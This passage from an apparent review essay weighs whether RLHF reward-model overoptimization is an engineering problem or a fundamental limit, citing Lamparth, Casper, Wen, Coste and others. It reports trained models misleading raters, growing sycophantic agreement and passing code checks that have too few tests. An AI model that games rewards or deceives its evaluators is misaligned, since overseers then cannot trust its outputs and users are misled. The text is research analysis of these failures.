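Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies, a common way to check remedies, can't detect the problem. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference policy and have identical scores on that set, even if the researcher knows the true reward. After optimization, one case is a clean success, one succeeds but also increases another bias, one is a substitution, and one is an overcorrection that lowers the true reward. Researchers can distinguish the four by testing the trained policies' own outputs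 and also measuring the other biases.

They examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to confirm a clean success. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own retests. Twelve others reported that the trained policy's outputs improved, but not whether other biases had grown. This is evidence of incomplete testing, and many of the remedies may work well.

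Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier seen a similar side effect when training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers. A developer can respond by measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that this can show only that none of the measured biases has grown.

### The case for engineering

On the engineering view, a developer needs a policy that is better than the starting one and a way to notice when it stops improving, but not a perfect reward model. Larger reward models, more comparisons, ensembles and regular retraining allow more improvement before the policy gets worse. Coste and colleagues come close to saying that the problem is solved, at least in their experiments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more cautious. It treats overoptimization as a central concern and tells developers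 to evaluate the final system with new human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

Defenders of this view have a good answer to the claim that every proxy fails, which is that any method that optimizes an objective depends on one that somebody wrote or learned, and hand-written objectives have often failed too. Rejecting RLHF because its proxy is imperfect would mean rejecting nearly every alternative. Even Skalse and colleagues, who doubt that learned rewards are safe to optimize, recommend limiting the optimization and validating the policy before deployment, which careful developers already try to do.

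### The case for a limit

Casper and colleagues think that particular problems show a limit of learning from human feedback, and Wang and colleagues think the same of rewards that compress many aims into one number. Their best argument is that the remedies, including new comparisons, held-out judgments and gold models fitted to human preferences, all depend on people at some point. If people consistently approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward models in an ensemble all learn to favor it, and the final evaluation shows an improvement.

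Lambert, who mostly takes the engineering view, asks a related question about how far optimizing what paid contractors produce can go when users want something else. Lang and colleagues' mathematics also supports the argument, because it shows that raters with very different goals can sometimes give identical feedback.

People can judge many outputs well if they have time, tools or a program that runs the code. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment had little time, and the training there may not have resembled ordinary RLHF. The case for a limit is therefore strong for answers that people couldn't check even with help, but it isn't clear how much of a chatbot's ordinary work involves such answers.

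### A sociotechnical objection

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback? Contradictions and Limitations*, doubt that better judgments would be enough. They criticize the common goal of making models helpful, harmless and honest. These aims can conflict, and people disagree about what each requires, so we can't use a score to settle how to balance them.

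One conflict they discuss is between user-friendliness and deception. A chatbot that talks like a caring person may be pleasant to use but can also give a false impression of what it is. Raters who judge single replies may reward the warmth without anyone having decided that the false impression is acceptable. The researchers also argue that safety depends on the whole system in which people use a model, including the organizations around it, so training the model isn't enough. They extend the criticism to feedback from AI models, which is used to pursue the same goals.

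Their argument is conceptual and can't be used to predict how often any of the three failures will occur. A defender of RLHF can also reply that people's disagreement about values is a problem for every method of alignment, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Still, ensembles and better-informed raters don't address the objection. Suppose raters knew all the facts about a flattering reply and half of them still preferred it. The developer would have to decide whose preference should count, and couldn't settle this by collecting more comparisons.

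### When is a remedy still RLHF?

Casper and colleagues call a problem fundamental if overcoming it takes a method other than RLHF, so the label depends on what counts as RLHF. They define RLHF as the combination of human feedback, a reward model and an optimized policy.

When an AI assistant points out possible errors and a person then chooses between two replies, all three parts are still present, so this is RLHF. If the assistance helps raters catch answers that used to fool them, that improvement would count under the test as a success within RLHF. If an AI model instead compares the replies by itself, following instructions a person wrote, no human judges any reply, and most people would call this a different method.

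The test gives no clear answer for cases between these. If raters accepted the assistant's recommendation 95 percent of the time, the procedure would still be RLHF, but most of the judgment would come from the assistant, and its errors would become the reward model's errors. Calling the method RLHF wouldn't tell a developer whether the raters could notice when the assistant was wrong.

If a program rewards answers by comparing them with a known solution, the method isn't RLHF, because it needs neither raters nor a learned reward model. A strict reading of the definition would also exclude the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, which is among the main evidence that RLHF misleads raters, because it used a program's simple tests in place of raters' approval. But those tests were designed to reproduce the raters' weaknesses.

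Training without RLHF doesn't guarantee avoiding its failures either. A program that checks code with too few test cases rewards incorrect code that passes them. OLMo 3 came to agree more with users' opinions during a final training stage that used checkable rewards. Many developers combine such a stage with preference training, so a chatbot may learn mathematics from a program's rewards and its manner from raters' preferences. The test therefore can't classify the chatbot as a whole.
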